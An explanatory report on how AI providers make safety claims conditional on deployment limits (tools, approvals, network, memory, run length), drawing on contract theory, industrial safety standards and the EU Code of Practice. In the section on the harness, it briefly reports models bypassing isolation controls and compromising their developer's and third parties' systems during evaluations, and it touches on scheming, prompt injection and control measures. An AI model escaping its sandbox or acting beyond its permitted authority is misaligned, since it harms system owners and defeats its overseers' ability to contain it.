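# Tool access, permissions and autonomy as stated assumptions in safety claims for AI agents

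## What it means to make a safety claim depend on deployment limits

A safety claim for an AI model is a statement by its developer that the model will not cause a certain harm, or will cause it only with an acceptably low probability. The claim is conditional if it covers only deployments within certain limits, such as those in which the model has no open internet connection and a person approves every payment. Many companies deploy models that another company developed. When they connect a model to their own tools and data, they choose the settings that determine whether the developer's condition holds.

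### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes early chatbots as answering each question in a single pass, with no outside feedback or lasting memory. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions. The model proposes an action, such as a database query. Software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. This repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an agent handling receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, and submits the expense through the company's system. The same model could read the receipts by itself, but it needs tools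 to submit the expense. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

The harness is the software around the model that passes it tool results, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide it into eight components, which exclude the model's weights and the outside systems on which the agent acts. A model's performance varies a good deal with its harness. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 1 of 50 mobile software tasks (2%) in one coding harness and 6 (12%) in another. On a different benchmark, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for them and 6.7% in a general-purpose one.

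Safety results also depend on the harness. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to third parties. Those evaluations ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. Gertler and colleagues write that, on a test OpenAI developed afterwards, a production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. That figure applies only to that test, but it gives providers good reason to tie a safety claim to a particular setting and integrators good reason to ask whether the claim holds in a different one.

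### Provider, integrator and end user

The provider is the company that develops a model and makes it available to others. The integrator is the company or person that builds an agent on that model and sets its tools, permissions and approvals. The end user gives the agent its tasks. Real supply chains have more roles than these three. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists model developers, platform providers, toolmakers, application developers, the deploying organisation and its end users. One company may hold several of these roles. A provider that sells a finished agent, as Anthropic does with its coding product Claude Code, acts as integrator for the settings it ships.

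End users can also change the settings. In Anthropic's desktop application, they choose which tools to turn on and whether each kind of action is allowed, needs approval or is blocked. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, in which a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command stays in force for that project or command. The limits on an agent may therefore loosen gradually after the integrator has finished its work.

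European law makes a related distinction between a model and a system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no legal definition of "AI agent", but an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The provider controls the model, but someone else often controls the rest of the system.

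### Five kinds of limit

An agent's authority is everything it is able and allowed to do in a deployment, as determined by its tools, data, network access, required approvals, memory and run length. IMDA uses the word more narrowly, for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, and treats the agent's freedom to decide how to act separately. A stated limit is a bound on authority that a provider names as a condition of its safety claim. Anthropic encourages customers to think carefully about which tools and data they give an agent, but this is advice rather than a stated limit, because no safety claim depends on customers following it.

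Stated limits fall into five kinds, and an online shop's refund agent can serve to illustrate them.

- Tool permissions fix which tools the agent can use and how, for instance reading the order database without writing to it. They prevent a mistaken or manipulated agent from doing damage that its task never called for, such as deleting records.
- Approval steps are points at which the agent must wait for a person to allow an action, say a refund above a set amount. They guard against harmful actions that nobody can easily undo.
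- Limits on network access confine the agent to certain sites, or cut it off from outside altogether. They keep customer data in, and they keep out prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or an email for the agent to read.
- Limits on persistent memory restrict what the agent can store in one session and read in later ones. They stop private data, or a falsehood that an attacker has planted, from passing out of one customer's session into the next.
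- A cap on run length fixes how long, or for how many actions, the agent works before it stops or a person takes over. It prevents an early error from growing through later steps while nobody is looking, as when an invented stock figure leads a purchasing agent to order far too much.

The effect of each limit depends on the others. IMDA rates access to sensitive data as a greater risk when the agent also has persistent memory, and access to outside systems raises the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. A provider that has tested its model with all five limits in place therefore knows rather little about a deployment with only four.

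### Enforced limits and instructed limits

The same stated limit can be implemented in two ways. Suppose the refund agent must not pay out more than 200 euros. The integrator can program the payment tool to reject larger sums, whatever the model outputs. Or the integrator can instruct the model not to issue refunds over 200 euros, which works only to the extent that the model follows its instructions.

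Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the product's software, not the model, enforces permission rules. Written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. A rule that denies a whole tool also removes that tool from the model's view. IMDA advises organisations to prefer enforced limits, and warns in a case study that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its prompt. It accepts softer safeguards where no fixed rule can capture the risk, as with harmful content that takes many forms.

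Telling a model to respect a limit is less reliable than enforcing the limit, and it also makes a conditional safety claim at least partly circular. Suppose the provider assumes that the agent cannot pay out more than 200 euros, but the integrator has only told the model not to. The assumption then holds only if the model behaves well, which is what the claim was supposed to establish. An integrator who ticks the box "refund limit in place" may never notice the problem.

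Deployment limits can be enforced by a sandbox and by permission rules. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that fixes which files, networks and processes the agent's code can reach. Permission rules set what the agent may do inside the sandbox without asking. Gertler and colleagues point out that the two fail independently. An agent in an intact sandbox can still destroy the files in its own workspace, and no permission rule can contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. An integrator that reports a single "security layer" has not told the provider which of these failures it has ruled out.

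### Safety cases and what they assume

A careful safety claim usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written it into their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the classic definition, which covers safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". The versions used for advanced AI keep this condition, with phrases such as deployment "to a particular setting", so every safety case is conditional on a setting. The debate about agents is over who chooses the conditions, since nobody in it seriously proposes a claim without them.

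An assumption in a safety case is a statement that the argument uses but does not establish. For example, a provider might argue that the refund agent will not leak customer data because a leak needs a route out, the only routes are the network and outgoing email, and the agent has neither. The last step is an assumption about the integrator's deployment, so evidence about the model cannot establish it. If it is false, the argument does not support its conclusion, however good the provider's tests were.

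Safety cases can leave assumptions about the system and its deployment unstated. Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its harness, long-term memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant some of DeepMind's staff or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system and environment that the argument assumes. Assumptions about tools and approvals can also become false within a month of release. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers because they tend to write a safety case for the moment of release, whereas safety engineers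 maintain one from early design until the system goes out of service.

### The assume-guarantee form

Engineers who build systems from separately made parts have a precise notation for claims of this kind. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, set out the general theory. A contract is a pair (A, G), in which A is an assumption about a component's environment and G is what the component guarantees in return. For an AI agent, let M be the model and let E be a deployment, meaning everything around the model: harness, tools, data, network and the people who approve actions. Following the definition in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), M meets the contract if

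> for every deployment E: if E satisfies A, then M running in E satisfies G.

The provider must show this for every deployment that satisfies A, which is demanding. If A consists only of "no open network", the claim also covers deployments with powerful internal tools, permanent memory and week-long runs, and tests sample only a few of these. The integrator must show that its own deployment, E₀, satisfies A. Both results are needed to conclude that M running in E₀ satisfies G.

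*Using Contract-based Component Specifications for Virtual Integration Testing and Architecture Design* (Damm, Hungar and colleagues, 2011) gives a contract for a wheel brake with two sensors on the pedal. The assumption, A, is that both sensors always send the same signal. The guarantee, G, is that the brake line responds to the pedal within 10 milliseconds. If one sensor drifts and A becomes false, the brake may still respond in 8 milliseconds or may not respond at all, and the contract gives no reason to expect one over the other. Damm and colleagues describe a part in this situation as used "out of specification".

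*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this form to agents, using refunds as an example. The assumption, A, is that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may pay out. The guarantee, G, is that the agent pays out no more than the authorised amount. A and G can each hold or fail, which gives four possible outcomes with different implications for the provider's claim.

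| Does the deployment satisfy A? | Does G hold? | Consequence for the provider's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The outcome agrees with the claim |
| Yes | No | The outcome refutes the claim |
| No | Yes | The outcome neither supports nor refutes the claim |
| No | No | Harm has occurred, and the claim still stands |

People often misread the lower half of the table, where A is broken. The provider's evidence for G depended on A, so G is now unsupported until somebody produces new evidence for the actual deployment. G may still be true, since an agent with far too much authority may run for a year without incident. Concluding that G must be false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Xiao and colleagues build this distinction into their monitoring software, which records a failed assumption and a violated guarantee as separate verdicts. When the software controls an agent live, it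 blocks the action in either case, which is sensible if the operator doesn't want to risk testing G in live use.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* (2026) argues that this strict reading suits language models badly because their inputs and plans are always somewhat approximate. It proposes contracts in which a small breach of A weakens G by at most a proportional amount. Under such a contract, a shop whose staff skip one approval in a hundred would keep most of its assurance. However, the paper concedes that methods for working out these tolerances for agents do not yet exist. The provider would also have to gather evidence from outside its own limits, since tests that respect A cannot show how fast safety declines beyond it.

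An integrator does not have to establish every part of A alone. In the scheme of Damm and colleagues, either another component's guarantee covers an assumption, or it becomes an assumption of the assembled system. For example, a sandbox that reliably blocks outside connections can cover "no open network". "A person checks each large refund" is harder to cover, and a software firm that sells the refund agent to shops will probably have to pass that condition on to them.

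The notation puts almost no restriction on A. If no deployment could meet A, every model satisfies the contract, because there is no deployment in which G has to hold. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) calls such contracts "incompatible", and software by Xiao and colleagues checks for them. But a contract passes that check if even one conceivable deployment satisfies A. A provider could promise nearly anything by assuming a disconnected computer, no tools and a person reading every output. Engineers can rank contracts, treating one as stronger if it assumes less and guarantees more, but the ranking doesn't set a minimum strength. In the industries that Damm and colleagues have in mind, the buyer sets one, since the company that assembles the system checks whether the parts' contracts fit together before it hires the suppliers. But the provider of a general-purpose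 model writes A before it knows who the integrators will be.

Each limit that a provider adds to A makes its safety claim easier to prove and leaves more for integrators to do. If most integrators then grant their agents wider authority than A allows, the claim can be true and well supported but apply to hardly any agent in use. People disagree about whether the provider may therefore choose A freely. Some think it may, as long as it states its limits plainly, because the integrator decides what the agent may do. Others think a provider has to answer for the authority it can expect integrators to grant.

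## The view that a provider may state limits and claim safety within them

The case for letting a provider choose its own limits starts from the fact that the provider and its customers know different things. A provider knows how it trained its model and how the model behaved in tests, but not that a particular shop caps refunds at 200 euros or that one overworked employee checks them. The shop knows both of these facts but cannot inspect the model's training. Manufacturers of industrial safety equipment have the same problem. The industry guide *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (The 61508 Association, 2022) lists what an engineer must know before building a part into a safety system: the part's failure data, the design of the surrounding system, the conditions on site, and the facilities for testing and maintenance. The manufacturer typically supplies the failure data and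 has no direct knowledge of the rest.

The integrator also decides how much authority the agent has. If a shop lets its agent pay out money without approval, the provider usually has no say. People who hold this view conclude that the provider should answer for the model and the integrator for the authority it grants.

Supporters of this view can also argue that a claim without limits would have to hold in the riskiest deployment anyone might build. The provider would then either make no claim or restrict the model for everybody, and a shop with a tightly limited agent would be held to precautions meant for agents that run unsupervised for a week. Suppliers to process plants, carmakers and railways already avoid this choice by making safety claims for parts without knowing where those parts will be used.

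### The safety manual under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. Individual industries base their own standards on it. A manufacturer that claims its part complies must supply a safety manual with all the information an integrator needs to use the part safely. The 61508 Association gives a checklist of 22 items, including the part's intended applications, each way it can fail, the restrictions on its use, any functions that nobody should rely on for safety, and how to report a failure. The manufacturer must also justify the claims in the manual.

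Buyers often look for a certificate instead, although the standard does not require one. A part with a certificate but no manual does not comply. The certificate may show only the best case, and the same product can fail to qualify for any safety rating in a different configuration. The rating, called a safety integrity level (SIL), applies to a complete safety function, such as a sensor, a controller and a valve working together, so even an excellent controller doesn't guarantee any particular level for the plant.

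Software designers, like AI providers, cannot consider every state in which someone might use their product, so they design on assumptions, and the manual has to state them. If integrators can configure a product in many ways, as with a programmable safety controller, the manual must set out which combinations achieve which safety level, and possibly which ones they must not use for safety. The more flexible the part, the more detail the manufacturer must give. By this standard, a provider that tells integrators only to use its model "with appropriate human oversight" has stated almost none of its assumptions.

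The arrangement looks stable. The 61508 Association expects a new edition of the standard in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*, and the draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps both the manual and the duty to justify its claims. However, the Association warns that manufacturers' data can rest on assumptions that don't fit the buyer's application. It also repeatedly tells engineers not to rely on the certificate alone, presumably because some of them don't read the manual.

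### How ISO 26262 handles a part without a vehicle

ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The standard allows such a part to be used in several different systems "when the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration" (quoted in *Certify the Uncertified*, 2022). *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, applies the method to software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader (a construction machine) to a preset position.

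1. The supplier assumes the requirements. It has no vehicle, so it imagines one, along with the hazards to which its part could contribute. Šljivo and colleagues assume a loader with a control lever, a sensor for the arm's angle and a speed signal. They consider two hazards, an arm that moves unexpectedly and a leak of hydraulic fluid, and derive six safety requirements. One is that the arm must stop within 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) of the preset position.

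2. The supplier develops the part to meet those requirements and attaches evidence to each guarantee. Unit tests, for example, support the guarantee that the software switches itself off above a set speed.

3. The supplier hands over its assumptions, usually in a safety manual. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, defines this manual as the constraints and required activities for integrating the part. For the lifting arm, the integrator must set the switch-off speed no higher than 20 km/h. The stopping accuracy holds only if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and the arm's mechanism deviates by no more than 0.01.

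4. The integrator checks the assumptions against its own vehicle and compares the assumed requirements with the real ones. Šljivo and colleagues do this for two loaders. The smaller one often works outside construction sites, and its manufacturer fits a better sensor and adds a check on the stored position, so the accuracy guarantee applies.

5. If an assumption is false, the integrator carries out an impact analysis to find out what depends on it. The larger loader does not meet the assumption about the arm's mechanism, so its manufacturer cannot use the accuracy guarantee. It doesn't need to, because that machine works on closed sites at tasks that require little precision. In another vehicle the same mismatch might force a redesign.

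Šljivo and colleagues separate assumptions that every user must satisfy from assumptions that add a guarantee where they hold. The assumption about the speed setting is compulsory, and the one about the sensor's accuracy is optional. A model provider could do the same, so that an integrator who fails to meet one optional assumption loses only the guarantee that depends on it.

In the standard's first edition, the part that describes out-of-context elements, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), is a non-binding guideline. Šljivo and colleagues object that the standard tells engineers to assume and validate information about the context without telling them how.

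ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, whereas a language model can do harm while every component works as built. A second automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind, such as a working camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Suppliers can take the same approach under it. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), the supplier documents its assumptions of use, the part's known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and the carmaker then checks the assumptions at the level of the whole vehicle. This is probably the closer model for AI, since a provider can describe a weakness, such as susceptibility to hidden instructions in emails, without claiming to have removed it.

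### Application conditions on the railways

The railway signalling standard EN 50129 has a new edition from 2026. The British version, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), distinguishes generic products, generic applications (which cover a class of uses) and specific applications (such as a single installation). Once a railway in one country has accepted a generic product or application, the standard is meant to help railways in other countries accept it too. This shared acceptance does not extend to individual installations, which the standard covers separately.

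Safety-related application conditions connect these levels. They are rules that a supplier attaches to its product and that the user must follow for the supplier's safety claim to hold. For instance, a manufacturer of track sensors might require an inspection every six months. Bitsch and Gough (2012), in *Safety-related Application Conditions*, explain that railways increasingly assemble signalling systems from different suppliers' modules, and that the conditions provide the clear safety boundaries needed between them. But a very long list of conditions is hard to manage, and strict conditions can make a product nearly unusable. An ambiguous condition is worse, because the railway may never take the precaution the supplier intended.

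A railway must still assess the whole system when it has a supplier's safety claim. The *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), states that somebody must assess the risk whenever a new element enters a system or an existing one changes, however small the change. A model provider that cites the railways as a precedent must also accept that its claim is an input to the integrator's assessment, not a substitute for it.

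### Component safety cases for AI models

The idea of building one safety case on another had been applied to AI by 2022, when Adler and Klaes proposed in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that suppliers of AI components write safety cases whose claims hold under stated assumptions. As in the contracts of Damm and colleagues, the manufacturer of the full system passes on to its users any assumption that no other component covers. For example, an infrared camera detects workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear.

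An August 2026 proposal applies this to general-purpose models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, recommend that developers of the most advanced models publish component safety cases, which customers could use in safety cases for their own systems. They made the recommendation after trying to use Google DeepMind's published case on behalf of a fictional robotics company, with limited success. Developers do not currently supply such cases, they write, although suppliers in every other safety-critical market do. A component safety case should contain:

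- Safety application conditions: the assumptions of use under which the claim holds, and what the integrator must do to satisfy them. Barrett and colleagues name the IEC 61508 safety manual, the ISO 26262 assumptions of use and the railway conditions as their models.
- Support for analysing failures and vulnerabilities: a description of how the model can fail, how someone could attack it and how it might scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals of its own. The developer should add a reliability analysis, so that integrators can judge how much each failure matters and how often their own safeguards will have to deal with it.
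- Data for calibrating an adversary model. An integrator that designs controls against a misbehaving agent has to assume how capable that agent is. The developer should publish its capability tests in a form that supports this estimate and tie the results to an identified configuration, so that the integrator can tell when they no longer apply.

The second and third items go beyond what the view requires, which is only that a provider state its limits and prove its claim within them. Barrett and colleagues also want the provider to describe what the model might do if the integrator's controls fail, because an integrator needs that information to design good controls.

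People who hold this view would welcome a component case that assumed nothing about oversight and showed that the model is unable to do serious harm. But they expect that this argument will soon fail for the most capable models, and they know of no published case showing that a model is safe in every setting because its goals are sound. If they are right, providers of those models can claim safety only under stated conditions.

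Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to write a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's development, because the stages affect one another and a reviewer should judge them together. A component case could cause a similar problem if an integrator treated it as the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues guard against this by insisting that safety is a property of the complete system, including its people and organisations, and that a provider should design its documents to fit into a larger case.

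### Sample conditions for a refund agent

Suppose a provider makes a safety claim for customer-service agents that issue refunds for online shops. It claims that the agent issues a wrong refund in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, and that no refund above 50 euros goes out without a staff member's approval. All figures in this example are invented. The table gives one condition for each of the five kinds of limit, along with the evidence that is valid only if that condition holds.

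| Limit | Condition | Evidence that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | The agent can read the current customer's orders and request one refund per order. The payment tool rejects any sum above 200 euros or above the price paid. | Tests in which people tried to trick the agent into wrong refunds, all with these two tools and no others |
| Approval steps | A staff member approves each refund above 50 euros and handles at most 40 requests an hour. | A trial in which staff, working at that rate, reviewed a mixture of correct and wrong refunds |
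| Network access | The agent can reach only the order system, the payment service and the customer's chat window. | Prompt-injection tests that hid instructions in chat messages and order notes, but not in web pages or emails |
| Persistent memory | None. The harness deletes the agent's notes when a conversation ends. | 30,000 test conversations, each of which began with an empty memory |
| Run length | A staff member takes over after 30 actions or 20 minutes, whichever comes first. | The error rate in those conversations, none of which exceeded either limit |

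The claim determines how many test conversations are needed. Suppose the agent made no wrong refund in any of the 30,000. If its true error rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^30,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 10,000 and lower when *p* is higher. The provider can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. For a shop with 1,000 conversations a day, that means no more than about one wrong refund every ten days, costing at most 50 euros, or 200 if a staff member wrongly approves it.

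The calculation treats the conversations as independent, which is reasonable because of the condition that the agent keeps no memory between them. If the agent kept notes, a single false entry ("this shop refunds without a receipt") could spoil thousands of later conversations, and 30,000 test conversations that each began without notes would provide little evidence about that risk. The test conversations must also resemble the shop's real ones, so a careful provider would add conditions on language and type of goods. The error rate does not cover determined fraudsters, who choose their messages to make the agent fail, so the tests that try to trick the agent have to cover them.

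Some of the evidence depends on several conditions at once. For example, the provider may argue that one customer's data cannot reach another person, which requires both the network condition and the rule that the agent reads only the current customer's orders. Without that rule, the agent could reveal another customer's address in the chat window.

The shop has to show that it meets the conditions. A short test is enough for most of them. The shop can request a refund of 201 euros and confirm that the payment tool rejects it, try to open an outside website, and check that a second conversation contains nothing from the first. The approval condition is harder to show, because the shop needs records of how many requests each employee handled in an hour, both in December and in a quiet week in February.

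The provider could make four conditions compulsory and leave approval optional. A shop without approval steps could then still rely on the claim about the error rate, but not the one about refunds above 50 euros. A complete set of conditions would also include the model and harness versions and where to report failures. A shop that raises the refund cap to 2,000 euros has a mismatch in the ISO 26262 sense and needs an impact analysis before it can rely on the claim again.

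### The objection that a general-purpose model has no context

A brake controller has one job and few inputs, whereas the same language model may issue refunds, write software and answer medical questions, often for companies the provider has never heard of. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries and known ways of failing, and that modern AI systems have neither. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. A provider may also update the model without the system owner's consent, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration it has assessed. On this argument, the context a provider describes when it writes assumptions of use for its model doesn't exist.

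Supporters of stated limits reply that only the safety claim, not the model, needs a defined context. A provider can choose one class of use, such as refund agents, publish conditions and evidence for that class, and make no claim about the others, much as a railway supplier does with a generic application. Makers of general-purpose chips don't know their customers' products either. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) describes the out-of-context route as a way to develop generic components, such as microcontrollers, independently of any specific system. Engineers thus devised the method for components with many possible uses.

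To account for updates, supporters of this view say that a claim can apply to one identified version of the model and lapse when the provider changes it. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a fictional robotics company assesses a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5, including the permissions the company itself has set. If the company moves the agent to a newer version of the model, the agent may not add code to the company's products until the company has validated it again. This approach works only if providers keep old versions available for long enough and announce changes in advance.

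The reply deals well with the number of uses but less well with the variety of situations within a single use, because a manual can list only the failures that someone has found. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) describes engineers who verify a configurable chip design once for all its possible configurations, so that anyone can then use it in any context. Nobody can do that for a refund agent, because customers can type whatever they like. Adler and Klaes describe the same difficulty with mobile robots in open work yards, where engineers may overlook a kind of moving object, such as a cyclist, and the robot then swerves the wrong way.

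Reliability figures also support this view. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, SIL 4, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of machine-learning models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Their figures date from 2022 and concern image recognition and similar tasks, so they are weak evidence about the error rates of today's language models. Still, the gap between these rates is a reason a provider might prefer a claim that rests mostly on enforced limits, which hold even when the agent misunderstands the customer in a way no tester imagined.

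Limits of this kind can prevent only harm that depends on what they restrict. The refund agent could still give a customer false information about their legal rights, and none of the five conditions in the table would prevent it. The view is therefore most convincing for harms that require authority, such as spending money, deleting records or sending data elsewhere. When the text itself is harmful, the safety claim depends on the model's behaviour, and stated limits add little.

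The industries that set this precedent also require more from suppliers than a list of assumptions. *Certify the Uncertified* considers whether Jailhouse, a program that divides one computer between several separate systems, could qualify as an out-of-context element for cars. Its developers had not written it for vehicles and had published no planning or design documents, so someone would have to compile them from scratch. Feakins and colleagues, who want a safety case to begin at early design, argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. A provider that borrows the safety manual from these industries but offers only test results omits the harder part of their practice, which is showing that the system was developed carefully.

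A shop that installs a refund agent also differs from a carmaker. The carmaker has safety engineers and must validate a supplier's assumptions to comply with ISO 26262. The shop may have nobody who knows what a prompt injection is, and it may turn off the approval step the first time it gets busy. The provider could have foreseen this, even if supporters can say that the shop is at fault.

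## The view that a provider must cover the authority integrators can be expected to grant

People who hold this view accept that integrators decide what their agents may do, but they think a provider that sells its model for wide use has to show that the model is safe with the authority it can expect integrators to grant. The provider should not base a safety claim on an approval step if it can foresee busy integrators turning that step off, because a limit that most integrators will exceed cannot support the claim.

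In the notation of contracts, they want a minimum for A, the provider's assumption about the deployment. Let F be the set of deployments that the provider should expect. A is acceptable only if

> for every deployment E: if E is in F, then E satisfies A.

If a provider expects a third of shops to let their refund agents keep notes between conversations, it cannot include "no persistent memory" in A. It can either test the agent with memory or prevent shops from turning memory on, which removes those deployments from F. Stating the condition in a manual is not enough unless the provider has good reason to think shops will follow it.

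### The argument from knowledge and profit

Supporters of stated limits point out that providers and integrators know different things. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) starts from the same fact but gives the provider more to do. It assigns each task to the companies that have the information and have or could develop the ability to do it. Under the profile, model developers should therefore identify the reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of their models. Integrators should use the information developers give them, ask for more when they need it, and report back.

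A provider can learn a lot about how integrators build agents. If it hosts the model, it receives a description of each agent's tools along with the task. Public code and developer forums show which configurations are popular. But the provider can't tell from any of this whether an employee reads a refund request before approving it, and a provider that offers its model for download sees no traffic. The argument from knowledge is therefore stronger for tools and run length than for approvals.

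Providers also tend to have more expertise than integrators. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that some risks are best handled in the model. For example, a provider can train a model not to reproduce sensitive training data, which is more reliable than asking every integrator to build its own filter. The same reasoning applies to hidden instructions in emails, since small integrators are unlikely to all build good defences.

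The argument from profit is that a provider can earn more when its agents are given the authority that its safety claim excludes. A provider that charges by the amount of text its model processes earns more from an agent that works all day than from one that stops after 20 minutes. It therefore has a reason to write strict limits and little reason to make sure anyone keeps them. Gardhouse and colleagues point to American software suppliers, some of which shifted risk management onto end users, and warn that this can undermine safety when the people responsible have no practical control.

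Profiting from wider use is a reason to hold the provider responsible only if it could also have known about that use and done something about it. Integrators profit too, and chipmakers earn money from uses for which nobody holds them responsible.

The deployments a provider has to cover should depend on how bad the harm would be as well as on how common the deployments are. Asking whether most integrators exceed a limit does not help much. If 100,000 companies build agents on a model and only 5% exceed the limit, 5,000 companies still run agents outside the claim. That may be tolerable if the harm is wrong refunds, but if it is an attack on a hospital's computers, a single agent could be too many.

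### What the Code of Practice requires providers to test

The fullest written statement of this view is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter covers only systemic risks, meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through the companies that build on those models. Every signatory must assess four of them: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

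Before releasing a model, signatories must determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They justify this conclusion in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report has much the same purpose as a safety case.

In Recital (b), Signatories recognise that their assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the architecture of the system, the other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing resources available when it runs. The recital's stated reason is that these affect what the model does, for example by making safeguards less effective. This counters the argument a provider might make that an agent's tools are the integrator's responsibility because the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems. The glossary also treats versions of a model with access to different tools as versions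 of the same model, so a provider cannot assess only the version without tools.

Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk that lie partly outside the model, including access to tools and physical systems, the level of human oversight, interactions with other AI systems, and the number of businesses and end users. A provider therefore has to consider tools and approvals when it identifies risks. The list does not include persistent memory or run length, but it is not exhaustive. The European Commission cites this appendix when it says that providers' duties extend to the use of their models in agents, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

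Appendix 3.2 sets the rule for testing. Signatories must match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for instance with equivalent tools and scaffolding (roughly, the harness). They judge this from two sources:

- integrations planned or under consideration for the model
- integrations already in use for similar models, if the signatory knows of them and "cannot exclude a similar use" of its own model.

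A similar model is one with materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access, so it may belong to a competitor. Suppose a company is about to release a coding model and wants to assume that no agent built on it will have open internet access. The company knows that coding agents built on rival models already browse the web and download software packages, so it must test its model with internet access unless it can exclude that use.

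Samwald and colleagues don't define what it takes to exclude a use. A company that offers its model only inside its own closed sandbox has a good case that it has excluded other uses. A sentence in its terms of service makes a much weaker case, particularly if customers have ignored the same sentence before. The words "and/or" between the two sources also leave some doubt about whether a signatory must always consider both. However, another recital calls for interpreting the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

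Signatories must also minimise the risk of underestimating what a model can do. Together, these duties amount to a rule that providers test at the widest authority they expect integrators to grant. If a provider knows that some agents only read files, some run code, and some run code for a day with internet access, testing only the file readers would understate the risk.

The duty to consider similar models covers only integrations that a signatory knows about, which gives a provider a reason not to look for others. Measure 3.5 counters this by requiring signatories to monitor their models after release. It suggests methods only as examples, including watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use and collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. However, when signatories provide or deploy an AI system themselves, they must monitor the model as part of that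 system.

### Assumptions a provider may still make

The Code allows a provider's claim to be conditional. Under Measure 7.3(1)(b), the Model Report must explain the provider's uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. Measure 7.2(2) requires the report to give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold". For the coding model, one such condition might be that integrators let agents change software on live servers without approval.

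A railway supplier writes its application conditions for the user, whereas a signatory tells the regulator how the claim could fail, including through what integrators are likely to do.

Measure 7.6 then makes the provider respond to changes. Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The examples include the following:

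- one of the conditions in the report has come about
- the model has access to additional tools
- the model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.

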